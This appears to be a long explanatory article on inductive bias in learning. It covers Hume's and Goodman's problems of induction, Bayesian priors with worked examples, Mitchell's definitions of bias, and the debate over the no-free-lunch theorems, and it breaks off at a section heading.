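# Inductive bias and its description by Bayesian priors

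## Basic ideas about learning from examples

An inductive bias is anything other than fit to the observed data that makes a learner favour one generalisation over another. It matters because examples alone leave more than one generalisation open. The idea is used in statistics, epistemology and cognitive science. Researchers often express an inductive bias as a Bayesian prior, a set of probabilities that the learner assigns to the possible generalisations before it sees the data.

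### Learners and hypotheses

A learner is anything that uses observed data to make predictions or draw conclusions about cases it has not observed. Examples include a child working out what "dog" means and a program that sorts email. Mathematically, a learner is a function that takes a finite sequence of observations and returns a hypothesis or a prediction rule. Any such function counts as a learner, even if its predictions are poor. Some writers call these functions "inductive methods" or "scientists", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory* points out that the mathematical concept is the same under any label.

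*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the other terms with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict which ones in the market will be tasty. Her experience with other fruits suggests that colour and softness matter, so she buys some papayas, eats them, and notes the colour, softness and taste of each. These notes are the data. A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the data arise, here a rule that covers every combination of colour and softness, such as "orange papayas of middling softness are tasty and the rest are not". Her hypothesis space is the set of all the rules she can consider. Generalisation is using the papayas she has eaten to predict the taste of those she has not.

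She wants a low error rate on future papayas, but she cannot measure it. She can only count a rule's mistakes on the papayas she has already eaten, and a rule can easily do well on those and badly on future ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises. If a papaya exactly matches a tasted one in colour and softness, the rule repeats the recorded verdict, and otherwise it predicts "not tasty". This rule makes no mistakes on the data. But if colour and softness vary continuously, exact matches almost never occur, so the rule predicts "not tasty" for nearly every new papaya. If half of the island's papayas are tasty, it is wrong about half of the future ones, which is no better than tossing a coin.

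Counting the rules that fit the data shows how little the data determine. Suppose the newcomer sorts colour into five grades and softness into five, which makes 25 kinds of papaya, and suppose that all papayas of one kind taste the same. A rule labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2^25 possible rules, about 33.6 million. She tastes ten kinds and eliminates every rule that disagrees with her results, which leaves 2^15, or 32,768. Exactly half of these label any given untried kind tasty. Tasting more kinds reduces the number of remaining rules, but they stay evenly split on each untried kind until she tastes it.

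She can predict more if she considers fewer rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest rectangles, which are rules that count a papaya as tasty if it falls within one unbroken range of colours and one unbroken range of softness. The five-by-five grid has only 225 of these. Suppose a papaya of colour grade 2 and softness grade 2 was tasty, and so was one of colour grade 4 and softness grade 4. Every rectangle that covers both also covers grade 3 on both scales, so she can predict that a papaya of that kind is tasty without having tried one. The prediction depends on the restriction to rectangles as much as on the papayas she tried. If tastiness on the island does not follow a rectangle, she may be wrong, and she might not be able to tell from her notes so far.

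Word learning has the same structure as learning which papayas taste good. A child hears "dog" a few times in the presence of dogs. In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues list some of the meanings that might fit: all dogs, all mammals, all pets, all four-legged creatures, all dogs except Chihuahuas. Children have a further handicap because they mostly hear words applied correctly and are not systematically taught what a word excludes, whereas the newcomer to papayas tastes some bad ones. Children still learn word meanings from very few examples.

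### Hume's problem

The difficulty is much older than the study of learning algorithms. Hume gave it its classic form in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), using the example of bread. Bread had nourished him in the past, so he expected another loaf of the same colour and consistency to nourish him too. Hume accepted that everyone makes this inference and asked what reasoning could lead from the past experience to the expectation.

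Inference from observed cases to unobserved ones seems to need a further premise, that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma about how anyone could establish it. One way would be a demonstration, as in geometry, where denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. But a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Hume could easily conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The other way would be to argue from experience that nature will go on being uniform because it has been uniform so far. That argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to support the assumption is, in Hume's words, "going in a circle".

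Hume attributed such inferences to custom, or habit, which carries the mind from one case to the next. Scholars disagree about whether he also meant that they are unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them. Among the many replies to Hume, Immanuel Kant held that reason can establish some substantive truths about the world without relying on experience. Others, as Henderson explains, look for a demonstration that the conclusion is probable, since the first horn of Hume's dilemma rules out only a demonstration that it is certain. Whatever the outcome of this debate, a theory of learning needs only the narrower point that a record of past meals does not by itself imply anything about the next one, so a learner who forms an expectation has added something to the record.

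Hume also noticed that people do not make the same assumption about everything that looks alike. Few objects look more alike than eggs, he wrote, yet nobody expects all of them to taste the same. People do, however, expect bread to nourish them if it looks like bread that nourished them before.

### Goodman's new riddle of induction

Even if we set aside Hume's problem and assume that the future will resemble the past, that assumption alone does not produce a single prediction. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* with an argument that uses an invented word.

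An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a fixed date, say 1 January 2040, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. No object has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a miner dug up in 1900 is grue and stays grue, and a blue stone that nobody sees until 2041 is also grue.

Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green, and that all of them were examined before 2040. Call an object grue if it is green and first examined before 2040, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has then also been grue. From the same stones, one learner concludes that all emeralds are green, and another concludes that all emeralds are grue. They agree about every emerald already examined but disagree about the first one mined in 2040, which the first learner expects to be green and the second expects to be blue. Both have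 followed the advice to expect more of the same. In the formal terms used above, a function that returns "all emeralds are green" for any run of green emeralds is a learner, and so is a function that returns "all emeralds are grue" for the same run.

Whether "green" or "grue" needs a date in its definition depends on which colour words are basic. Goodman showed this in reply to the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition contains a date, while "green" is a plain word. He introduced "bleen" for things that are observed before 2040 and blue, or not observed before 2040 and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would define a green thing as one that is observed before 2040 and grue, or not observed before 2040 and bleen. The two pairs of definitions have the same form, so their form gives no reason to prefer one pair of words to the other.

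Richard Swinburne replied that people still apply the two words differently. Someone holding a stone can see that it is green without knowing what day it is, but she cannot tell whether it is grue without knowing when people first observed it. This seems right and is a fair reason to prefer "green". But it relies on a principle about which properties to project, and the emeralds examined so far are equally consistent with ignoring that principle. Goodman himself favored "green" because people have projected it successfully many times and have hardly ever projected "grue". W. V. Quine pointed to an inborn sense of similarity, which natural selection may have tuned to the properties that matter for survival.

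These answers differ a good deal, but each relies on something besides the observed green stones, whether a rule about predicates, a history of usage or an inherited sense of which things are similar. Nobody can follow the instruction "continue the pattern" without being told which patterns count.

### Bayes' rule

So far the learner has had to settle on one hypothesis. It can also spread its confidence over several, giving each a probability, and Bayes' rule is a formula for revising those probabilities when data arrive. The formula itself is elementary. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis h, and P(d | h) for the probability of the data d if h is true. The probability that h is true and that d occurs equals P(d | h) × P(h). It also equals P(h | d) × P(d), because one may take the two in either order. Setting these equal and dividing by P(d) gives

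P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum observe in *Bayesian models of cognition* that Bayes' rule becomes a theory of learning only when we interpret its probabilities as degrees of belief. P(h) is then the prior, the learner's probability for the hypothesis before seeing the current data. A prior may well reflect earlier experience, as the newcomer's ideas about papayas reflect other fruits. P(d | h) is the likelihood, which measures how strongly the hypothesis leads one to expect the data, not how probable the hypothesis is. P(h | d) is the posterior, the learner's probability for the hypothesis after taking the data into account. The denominator P(d) is the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the hypothesis space, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. Perfors and colleagues compare belief to a fixed mass that the data redistribute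 among hypotheses, so when one hypothesis gains probability, the others must lose the same amount in total.

Griffiths and his co-authors consider three explanations for a friend's cough. Lung cancer would make coughing very likely, but few people have it, so its likelihood is high and its prior is low. Stomach flu is common but seldom causes coughing, so its prior is high and its likelihood is low. A cold is common and causes coughing, so both are high. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which makes a cold much more probable than the other two.

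Usually the learner also wants to predict the next observation. It can do so without choosing a winner, by working out the prediction under each hypothesis and averaging them, with the posteriors as weights. This average is the posterior predictive. If each hypothesis fixes the probability of the next observation x on its own, whatever came before, it is

P(x | d) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h | d), with the sum running over all the hypotheses.

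### An example with two bags

In bag A, 80% of the balls are red, and in bag B, 20% are. Someone secretly picks one of the bags, draws a ball from it at random, shows that it is red, and puts it back. Which bag did they pick?

The hypothesis space has two members, bag A and bag B. The likelihood of a red ball is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. These likelihoods add up to one in this example, but likelihoods in general need not. A learner who thinks the two bags equally probable at the start gives each a prior of 0.5. The product of prior and likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. These products sum to 0.5, so the posterior for A after a red ball is drawn is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

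A second learner has reason to think that the person nearly always picks bag B, and so starts with a prior of 0.1 on A. The products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for A and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for B. They add up to 0.26, so the posterior for A is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Both learners saw the same ball, agree about what is in each bag, and calculated correctly, but the first now thinks the bag is probably A and the second thinks it is probably B.

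They also disagree about which colour is more likely on the next draw from the same bag. For the first learner, the probability of another red ball is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For the second, it is about 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or 0.38.

Odds make it easier to see where the disagreement comes from. With two hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, here 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The first learner goes from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of A, and the second from 1:9 to 4:9. The red ball multiplied both learners' odds by four, so their odds still differ by a factor of nine, as they did before the draw.

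More data can make such a gap unimportant in practice. Griffiths and colleagues describe a similar case with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Ten heads in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 357 to 1 in favour of the biased coin. A learner who began at 9 to 1 against that coin would finish at roughly 40 to 1 in its favour, and for most purposes would agree with a learner who began at even odds.

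Examples change a Bayesian learner's odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give those examples different probabilities. Suppose one hypothesis is that all emeralds are green and the other is that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before 2040 and blue otherwise. Under both hypotheses, every emerald examined before 2040 will be green, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for each stone and still 1 after a million. The learner's odds therefore don't change, and if it expects an emerald first examined in 2040 to be green, that preference was already in its prior.

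## What an inductive bias is, and why every learner has one

### Three definitions

In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined bias in a learning program as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. By this definition, a program is biased if it cannot express certain rules, prefers short rules to long ones, or keeps the first rule it finds that fits the examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, broadened the definition to any factor that influences how a learner forms or selects hypotheses, including consistency with the examples. They did not count background knowledge as a bias, because they saw it as helping to select one.

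Their example is a learner that has to work out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees that a small blue cube is stable and that a small red sphere rolls off. If it prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If it uses only shape, it may conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit what it saw, but the first implies that a small blue sphere is stable and the second implies that it is not.

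Mitchell gave a more exact definition in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook. A learner's predictions do not usually follow from its data by logic, so he asked what one would have to add to the data to make them follow. Write D for the examples, x for the description of a new case, and L(x, D) for the learner's classification of x after it has seen D. The inductive bias of the learner is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every possible truth and every set of examples of it,

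(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D),

where ∧ means "and" and ⊢ means "logically implies".

Suppose the newcomer to the island considers only rectangles, and makes a prediction only when all the rectangles that fit her notes agree. She liked one papaya graded 2 on both scales and another graded 4 on both, so she predicts that a papaya graded 3 on both will be tasty. Her notes imply this only when combined with the assertion that the tasty papayas on this island are those whose grades fall inside some rectangle. That assertion is her inductive bias.

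She need not have stated the assertion, or even thought of it. Mitchell remarks that a program's bias is only implicit in its code and in a sense exists "only in the eye of us beholders", although it is still a well-defined set of assertions. Under this definition, two learners have the same bias if they always make the same predictions from the same data, even if they work in quite different ways.

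The psychologist Thomas Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, uses "inductive biases" to mean the dispositions that lead a learner to favour one kind of hypothesis over another. He emphasises that these dispositions do not depend on the truth. For example, a learner that always fits a straight line has the same inductive bias whether its data come from a line or a curve. Its statistical bias, the gap between the truth and its average answer over many possible samples, does depend on the truth.

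The two definitions agree about most learners, but they describe different things. Mitchell's 1980 definition treats bias as a disposition to choose some generalisations over others. His later definition treats it as a set of assertions, which can be true or false, so one can ask whether a learner's bias is correct. A disposition can only suit a problem well or badly. Dispositions also vary in strength. A learner may slightly prefer straight lines and give them up after a few data points that fit poorly, and that slight preference is hard to express as a list of assertions.

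### Excluding hypotheses and ranking them

A learner can favour a hypothesis by leaving its rivals out of the hypothesis space, which is called a restriction bias or language bias. It can also keep the rivals in and rank them lower, which is called a preference bias or search bias.

Mitchell's chapter illustrates restriction with a program that learns on which days someone enjoys a sport. Six attributes describe a day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. Sky has three possible values and the others have two, which makes 96 kinds of day and 2^96 possible sets of enjoyable days, or about 8 × 10^28. The program is limited to conjunctions, such as "the sky is sunny and the wind is strong", and there are only 973 of these. Suppose the program is given three days that differ only in the sky, and the person enjoyed the sunny day and the cloudy day but not the rainy one. No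 conjunction fits these examples, because any conjunction that covers both enjoyable days must allow any sky, and so it covers the rainy day too.

ID3, a program that learns decision trees, shows the other kind of bias. A decision tree classifies a case by the answers to a series of questions about it, and with enough questions a tree can represent any set of days. ID3 is still biased because, as Mitchell (1997) points out in the lecture slides for his textbook, it prefers short trees and trees that place the most informative questions near the top. It moves on to a longer tree only if the shorter ones it tries do not fit.

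The difference matters most when the bias is wrong. If a restriction excludes the truth, no amount of data will lead the learner to it, whereas data can outweigh a preference. *Decision Tree Learning*, a page of course notes from Montana State University, therefore rates preference biases as better in general, but notes that some learners have both. Restrictions can still be useful. Gordon and desJardins call a bias strong if it leaves a small hypothesis space, and correct if that space includes the truth. A bias that is both lets a learner find the truth from few examples, because there are few hypotheses to eliminate.

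### Other meanings of "bias"

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from some standard of good reasoning. For example, people's estimates of a quantity tend to stay too close to a number they have just heard. An inductive bias is not in itself an error, and a learner may need one to get anything right. But an inductive bias may explain some judgements that look like errors. When people judge whether two things go together, they usually give more weight to cases where both are present than to cases where both are absent, which can look like a mistake. Griffiths cites work by McKenzie and Mikkelsen, who explained this by a belief that the two things are rare. If they are rare, finding them together is informative, while finding neither is expected.

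A social prejudice is an attitude towards a group of people. It can act as an inductive bias, for instance when someone generalises more readily from one bad experience with a foreigner than from one with a neighbour. Most inductive biases, such as a preference for straight lines, have nothing to do with social groups.

An inductive bias doesn't have to be innate. Griffiths points out that a prior may reflect data from other domains or limits on working memory, as well as innate constraints.

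### Some simple learners

Whether a learner that only memorises has an inductive bias depends on what it does with cases it has not seen. Mitchell describes a rote learner that stores its examples, looks up each new case, and gives no answer if the case is not there. Its answers follow from the data without any assumptions, so it has no inductive bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a memorising rule that predicts "not tasty" for every papaya that does not match a recorded one. This rule does have a bias, because its predictions about new papayas do not follow from the recorded examples alone.

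The newcomer's two tasty papayas also show how a learner with more bias can make more predictions. A rote learner can classify only those two of the 25 kinds. A learner that assumes the tasty kinds form a rectangle, and predicts only when every rectangle that fits the data gives the same label, can classify nine kinds, those between grades 2 and 4 on both scales. A third learner adopts the smallest rectangle that covers the tasty papayas, as a program that Mitchell calls Find-S does with conjunctions. It classifies all 25 kinds, nine as tasty and sixteen as not tasty. It can make the extra predictions because it also assumes that a papaya is not tasty unless the data and the rectangle assumption imply that it is.

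This assumption fits awkwardly into Mitchell's 1997 definition because, in ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The bold learner predicts that a papaya with grade 5 on both scales is not tasty, but it withdraws that prediction if such a papaya turns out to be tasty. Mitchell acknowledges in a footnote that such a bias involves a kind of default reasoning, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. His earlier definition and Griffiths's cover this case without adjustment.

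A nearest-neighbour learner gives each new case the label of the most similar case on record. With enough examples it can reproduce any labelling, so it excludes none. It still has a bias, because it assumes that similar cases have the same label and depends on a choice of how to measure similarity. Suppose a papaya with colour grade 2 and softness grade 5 was tasty, and one with colour grade 4 and softness grade 2 was not. The next papaya has grade 2 on both scales. It is three grades of softness away from the tasty papaya and two grades of colour away from the other, so the learner predicts that it is not tasty. If a grade of colour counts twice as much as a grade of softness, the distance to the other papaya becomes four, and the learner predicts that the new one is tasty.

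A learner can also predict the opposite of what it has seen. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from previous days whether it will be tasty. One possible learner always predicts the reverse of the day before, so its bias is the assumption that tasty and untasty days alternate. All three definitions count this as an inductive bias, just as they count the assumption that tomorrow will be like today, because none of them requires a bias to be sensible.

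### A learner with no bias

A learner might try to avoid a wrong bias by including every possible hypothesis and preferring none of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a small example. Each bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. If these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, there are 2^8 = 256 possible hypotheses about which kinds are tasty, and the unbiased learner starts with all of them.

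Suppose the learner tries six of the eight kinds of bowl and none is tasty. Only four of the 256 labellings fit this record. These four cover every combination of labels for the other two kinds, so they split evenly on each, as the remaining rules about papayas did. The learner has therefore learned nothing about whether either untried kind is tasty.

Taking a vote among the remaining hypotheses cannot help, however large the problem is, because the vote on any unseen case is tied. Mitchell explains that for every labelling that fits the data and makes an unseen case positive, there is another that is identical except that it makes this case negative. The second labelling also fits the data, since the data do not include that case, so the two votes cancel. Mitchell concludes that a learner without prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

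The unbiased learner therefore knows only what it has tried, like the rote learner. To predict anything about the other two kinds of oatmeal, it has to rule out some of the four remaining labellings or rank some below others. It might assume that smell alone determines taste, or prefer labellings with few exceptions. A learner can do without an inductive bias only if it never generalises.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

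A learner needs some bias to generalise, but this doesn't settle whether some biases are better than others. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published theorems that seem to imply that no bias is better than another, at least before one makes assumptions about the world. Schaffer called his version a conservation law for generalisation performance, but the theorems are now known by Wolpert's name, "no free lunch".

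Three of the oatmeal eater's breakfasts illustrate the idea. Each day is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule makes a prediction in each of seven situations: before any breakfast, after T, after N, and after TT, TN, NT and NN. There are 2^7 = 128 such rules. A rule's error is the share of its three predictions in a given history that are wrong. The table shows the errors of three rules that all predict T on the first day.

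| History | Always predict T | Repeat the day before | Reverse the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NTN | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each column contains one 0, three entries of 1/3, three of 2/3 and one 1. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, the same is true of all 128 rules. Over three days, a rule's predictions can be right or wrong in eight possible patterns. For each rule, every pattern belongs to exactly one history, because knowing what the rule predicted and whether it was right tells us what happened that day. One pattern has no mistakes, three have one, three have two and one has three. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, the same as guessing.

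The theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer extend this to the classification of cases by their features. They depend on four assumptions:

- The learner is a fixed function from data to predictions. It receives labelled examples and nothing else.
- Only its predictions about cases outside the data count. Wolpert calls this off-training-set error.
- A wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0. The result may fail for other ways of scoring.
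- All possible ways of labelling the cases are equally probable.

Under these assumptions, half of the labellings that fit the data make any given unseen case positive and half make it negative, so any prediction about that case has a probability of 1/2 of being wrong. This holds for every unseen case and every possible set of data, so averaging over them gives every learner an expected error of 1/2. The full theorem also allows for chance, as when two bowls of the same kind can taste different. Each kind then has its own probability of being tasty, and weighting all possible values of these probabilities equally again gives an expected error of 1/2.

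The restriction to unseen cases matters. Suppose that the learner has tried six of the eight kinds of oatmeal and is scored on all eight. A learner that remembers what it tried gets those six right and expects to get one of the other two wrong, for an expected error of 1/8. A learner that contradicts its records gets all six wrong and also expects to get one of the other two wrong, for an expected error of 7/8. Most learning theory scores predictions on all cases, including those in the data. Wolpert leaves out the cases already seen because repeating a record is not generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that if the labels are partly random, there is still something to estimate about a case already seen.

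Researchers often choose among learning methods by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that makes the fewest mistakes on the part they set aside. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that makes the most mistakes. Each procedure is a fixed function from data to predictions, so the theorems apply to both, and anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse when each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct actual cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine any scientist preferring it. He argues that scientists' universal preference for cross-validation reflects an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state mathematically.

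### The objection to equal weights

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that all labellings are equally probable. In a 1995 analysis that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, Rao and colleagues argued that this assumption is "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If every labelling is equally probable, the label of each unseen case is like a fair coin toss, which other tosses don't help to predict. It is therefore true but unsurprising that all learners do equally badly in such a universe.

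The same is true of a Bayesian learner. If it gives each of the 256 labellings of oatmeal a prior of 1/256, then after six bad bowls it gives each of the four remaining labellings a posterior of 1/4. Its probability that an untried kind is tasty is still 1/2, as it was at the start. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected a prior of this kind in 1950 because adopting it amounts to deciding never to let past experience influence one's expectations.

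Such a prior is also not neutral about what the world is like. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz worked out what it implies for an endless sequence of tasty and untasty days. Before any day is observed, it assigns probability 1 to the claims that half of the days will be tasty in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

Wolpert had considered this objection. He never held that all learners do equally well in practice, and his 2020 chapter describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. For any distribution over possible truths, a learner's expected error is the average of its error under each truth, weighted by that truth's probability. The world determines these probabilities, so a learner's performance depends on how low its error is under the more probable truths.

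In the three-breakfast example, suppose the history TTT has probability 1/2 and the other seven histories have probability 1/14 each. Using the errors in the table, the expected error is 2/7 for the rule "repeat the day before" and 4/7 for "reverse the day before". If TNT has probability 1/2 instead, the two expected errors swap. Each rule's errors still add up to 4 over the eight histories, so a rule that does well on some histories must do correspondingly badly on others.

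Wolpert therefore thinks that anyone who prefers learner A to learner B has to show that the actual distribution suits A. Showing only that the real world is not uniformly random is not enough, because as many non-uniform distributions favour B as favour A, and averaging over all of them gives the uniform result again.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not accept this. Counting distributions "equally" again requires a choice of weights, this time over the distributions. They also doubt that a probability distribution over possible truths means anything here. If the probabilities are someone's degrees of belief, nobody is obliged to make them uniform. If they are physical chances, somebody needs to explain what process draws a world at random from all possible worlds. They conclude that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution, because his claim that all learners are equivalent depends on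 it, and that he has not.

This seems right about the equivalence claim. But it gives no reason to prefer one learner to another before making assumptions, and the lack of such a reason is the part of Wolpert's argument that bears on inductive bias.

### No learner succeeds everywhere

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker result that involves no weighting. They call a learner "data-only" if its predictions depend only on the data. Every data-only learner does badly in some situation where another data-only learner does well, so none of them is universal.

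A simple version of the proof starts with any learner and any set of examples that does not cover all cases. If the true label of every unseen case is the opposite of what the learner predicts from those examples, the learner gets all the unseen cases wrong. Another learner, which ignores the data and always outputs the true labels for this situation, gets everything right. This second learner would be useless in almost any other situation, but it shows that perfect prediction was possible in this one. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David contains a version that measures error on all cases, seen and unseen. If the sample is no larger than half the number of possible cases, every learner faces some situation in which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors there.

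In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, the philosopher Gordon Belot (2020) asks how common the failures are. His learners watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before they see it. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, after some point, it predicts every digit correctly. Every learner succeeds on a countable set of sequences, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on an uncountable set, which is too large to number this way.

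If a learner succeeds on a sequence, the digits up to its last mistake form a finite string, and its own correct predictions determine all the digits after that. Each sequence it succeeds on therefore corresponds to a different finite string. Since there are only countably many finite strings but uncountably many infinite sequences, the learner fails on nearly all sequences.

Belot obtains similar results for a more lenient standard, which lets a learner make mistakes for ever as long as their share of all its predictions shrinks to zero. The sequences on which the learner succeeds are then uncountable too, but they form a meagre set. Meagreness can be defined by a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by any finite string they like. A set is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the sequence out of it. Here the second player can do so by adding,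 at each turn, enough digits that contradict the learner's predictions to make more than half of all its predictions so far wrong.

Some learners are nevertheless better than others. Given any learner, one can choose a sequence on which it fails and build a new learner that predicts this sequence until the data diverge from it, then copies the old learner. The new learner succeeds wherever the old one did, and also on the chosen sequence. Belot calls such results "better-but-no-best", because one can always repeat the improvement. They are consistent with the claim that no learner is universal but, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, conflict with the claim that all learners are equivalent. Belot also shows that every learner has an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the learner fails. For the strict standard, the twin can be a learner that reverses every prediction of the original, because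 the two can never both be right about the same digit.

Belot's results do not depend on any probability distribution over sequences, so they do not show that failure is likely. A meagre set can have probability 1. If a fair coin produces the digits, for example, the share of 1s approaches one half with probability 1, yet the sequences with this property form a meagre set. The results show that every learner has limits and that these differ between learners. How often a learner fails depends on the source of its data.

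### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the no-free-lunch theorems have misled people about ordinary learning methods, because many of those methods need more than data as input. A Bayesian learner also needs a prior. Empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the data, also needs a set of hypotheses to choose from. These methods take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is a set of hypotheses or a prior over them. The user expresses the inductive bias in the model, and can supply a different model for the next problem.

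For a method of this kind, they argue, the reasonable question is whether it makes good use of the model it receives. Learning theory can often prove that it does. Suppose that the examples are independent random draws from one source, which may be any source at all. Let the model contain a finite number |F| of hypotheses, and let n be the number of examples. The expected error of the hypothesis that empirical risk minimisation selects then exceeds the error of the best hypothesis in the model by at most

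√(ln |F| / 2n).

For the 225 rectangles on the grid of papayas, this comes to about 0.16 after 100 papayas and about 0.05 after 1,000. The bound grows slowly with the size of the model. For all 33.6 million possible rules on the same grid, it is about 0.09 after 1,000 papayas. The guarantee holds whether or not tastiness follows a rectangle. If tastiness does not, even the best rectangle may predict poorly, but the method will come close to that rectangle's performance.

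The opposite method selects the hypothesis with the most mistakes, and the same mathematics shows that it approaches the worst hypothesis in the model. Similarly, cross-validation comes close to the best of the methods it compares, and anti-cross-validation comes close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that, relative to the user's choice of model, the ordinary methods have a justification that their opposites lack.

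This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorems because it only promises to approach the best hypothesis in the model, which may itself do badly. Suppose a fair coin decides the label of each of a million possible cases. Every one of a few hundred hypotheses will then be wrong about very nearly half the cases, so a method that approaches the best hypothesis and one that approaches the worst will both have errors of about 1/2. The guarantee still holds, but it is useful only if the model contains a hypothesis that does well.

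Wolpert also objects that such guarantees usually concern error over all cases, seen and unseen, and that they treat the truth as fixed and average over the data that might have come up, whereas a learner knows its data and not the truth. He argues that turning them into claims about unseen cases, given the actual data, requires an assumption about how probable the various truths are, however large the set of possible cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that error over all cases and error over unseen cases are often nearly equal in practice. Both points can hold, because the guarantee describes how a method performs over many samples, while finding the probability that one particular prediction is right also requires a prior.

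One may also object that empirical risk minimisation has a bias of its own, whatever model it is given, since it assumes that hypotheses that did well on past data will do well on new data. Gordon and desJardins's broad definition, which includes consistency with the examples, would count this as a bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that one could call it a "meta-bias", but reply that it comes from the way the problem is set up. Past success is provably a good guide if past and future examples are independent draws from the same source, but the guarantee does not apply otherwise.

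The choice of model still needs a justification. Here Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a debate about Hume, who thought that all inductive reasoning depends on the principle that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused him of a logical slip. Every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it does not follow that they all require the same one. The newcomer on the island needs to believe something about papayas, not that nature as a whole is uniform. A specific belief about fruit is easier to justify in practice, because people can examine and test it. This does not answer Hume, because the belief rests on earlier inductions, which had assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this and conclude that the theorems do not change the problem of induction.

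Their defence also works best when one can separate the method from the model. They consider this separation much more contentious for deep neural networks, where what remains to be justified is not a clearly stated choice of model.

### Whether real problems favour some biases

If performance depends on the match between a learner and its problems, it matters what actual problems are like. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit this structure.

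Goldblum and his co-authors measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a piece of data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a very short program can print them. Most strings have no such program. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n−10) binary programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. A uniform distribution over labellings therefore puts nearly all its weight on labellings that can hardly be compressed. They observe that such data are extremely uncommon in practice. They also point to learners that prefer simple answers of every kind and can learn from low-complexity data in general. The theorems may therefore do little to restrict practical machine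 learning.

Wolpert had already replied to an earlier argument of this type, by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. In his view, such work assumes a prior that favours hypotheses with short programs, then shows that some learners do better than others under that prior. He writes that this is "completely consistent" with the theorems, because they allow learners to differ once someone has chosen a prior.

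Wolpert is right about the logic, but the argument from complexity adds the claim that real problems tend to have short descriptions. This favours learners that prefer short descriptions, whereas saying only that real problems are not uniformly random favours no particular learner. The evidence for the claim is that past problems have tended to have short descriptions. Relying on it for future problems is an inductive inference, so Hume's question applies to it as it does to the inference about bread.

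## How a prior states an inductive bias

### Three priors for one urn

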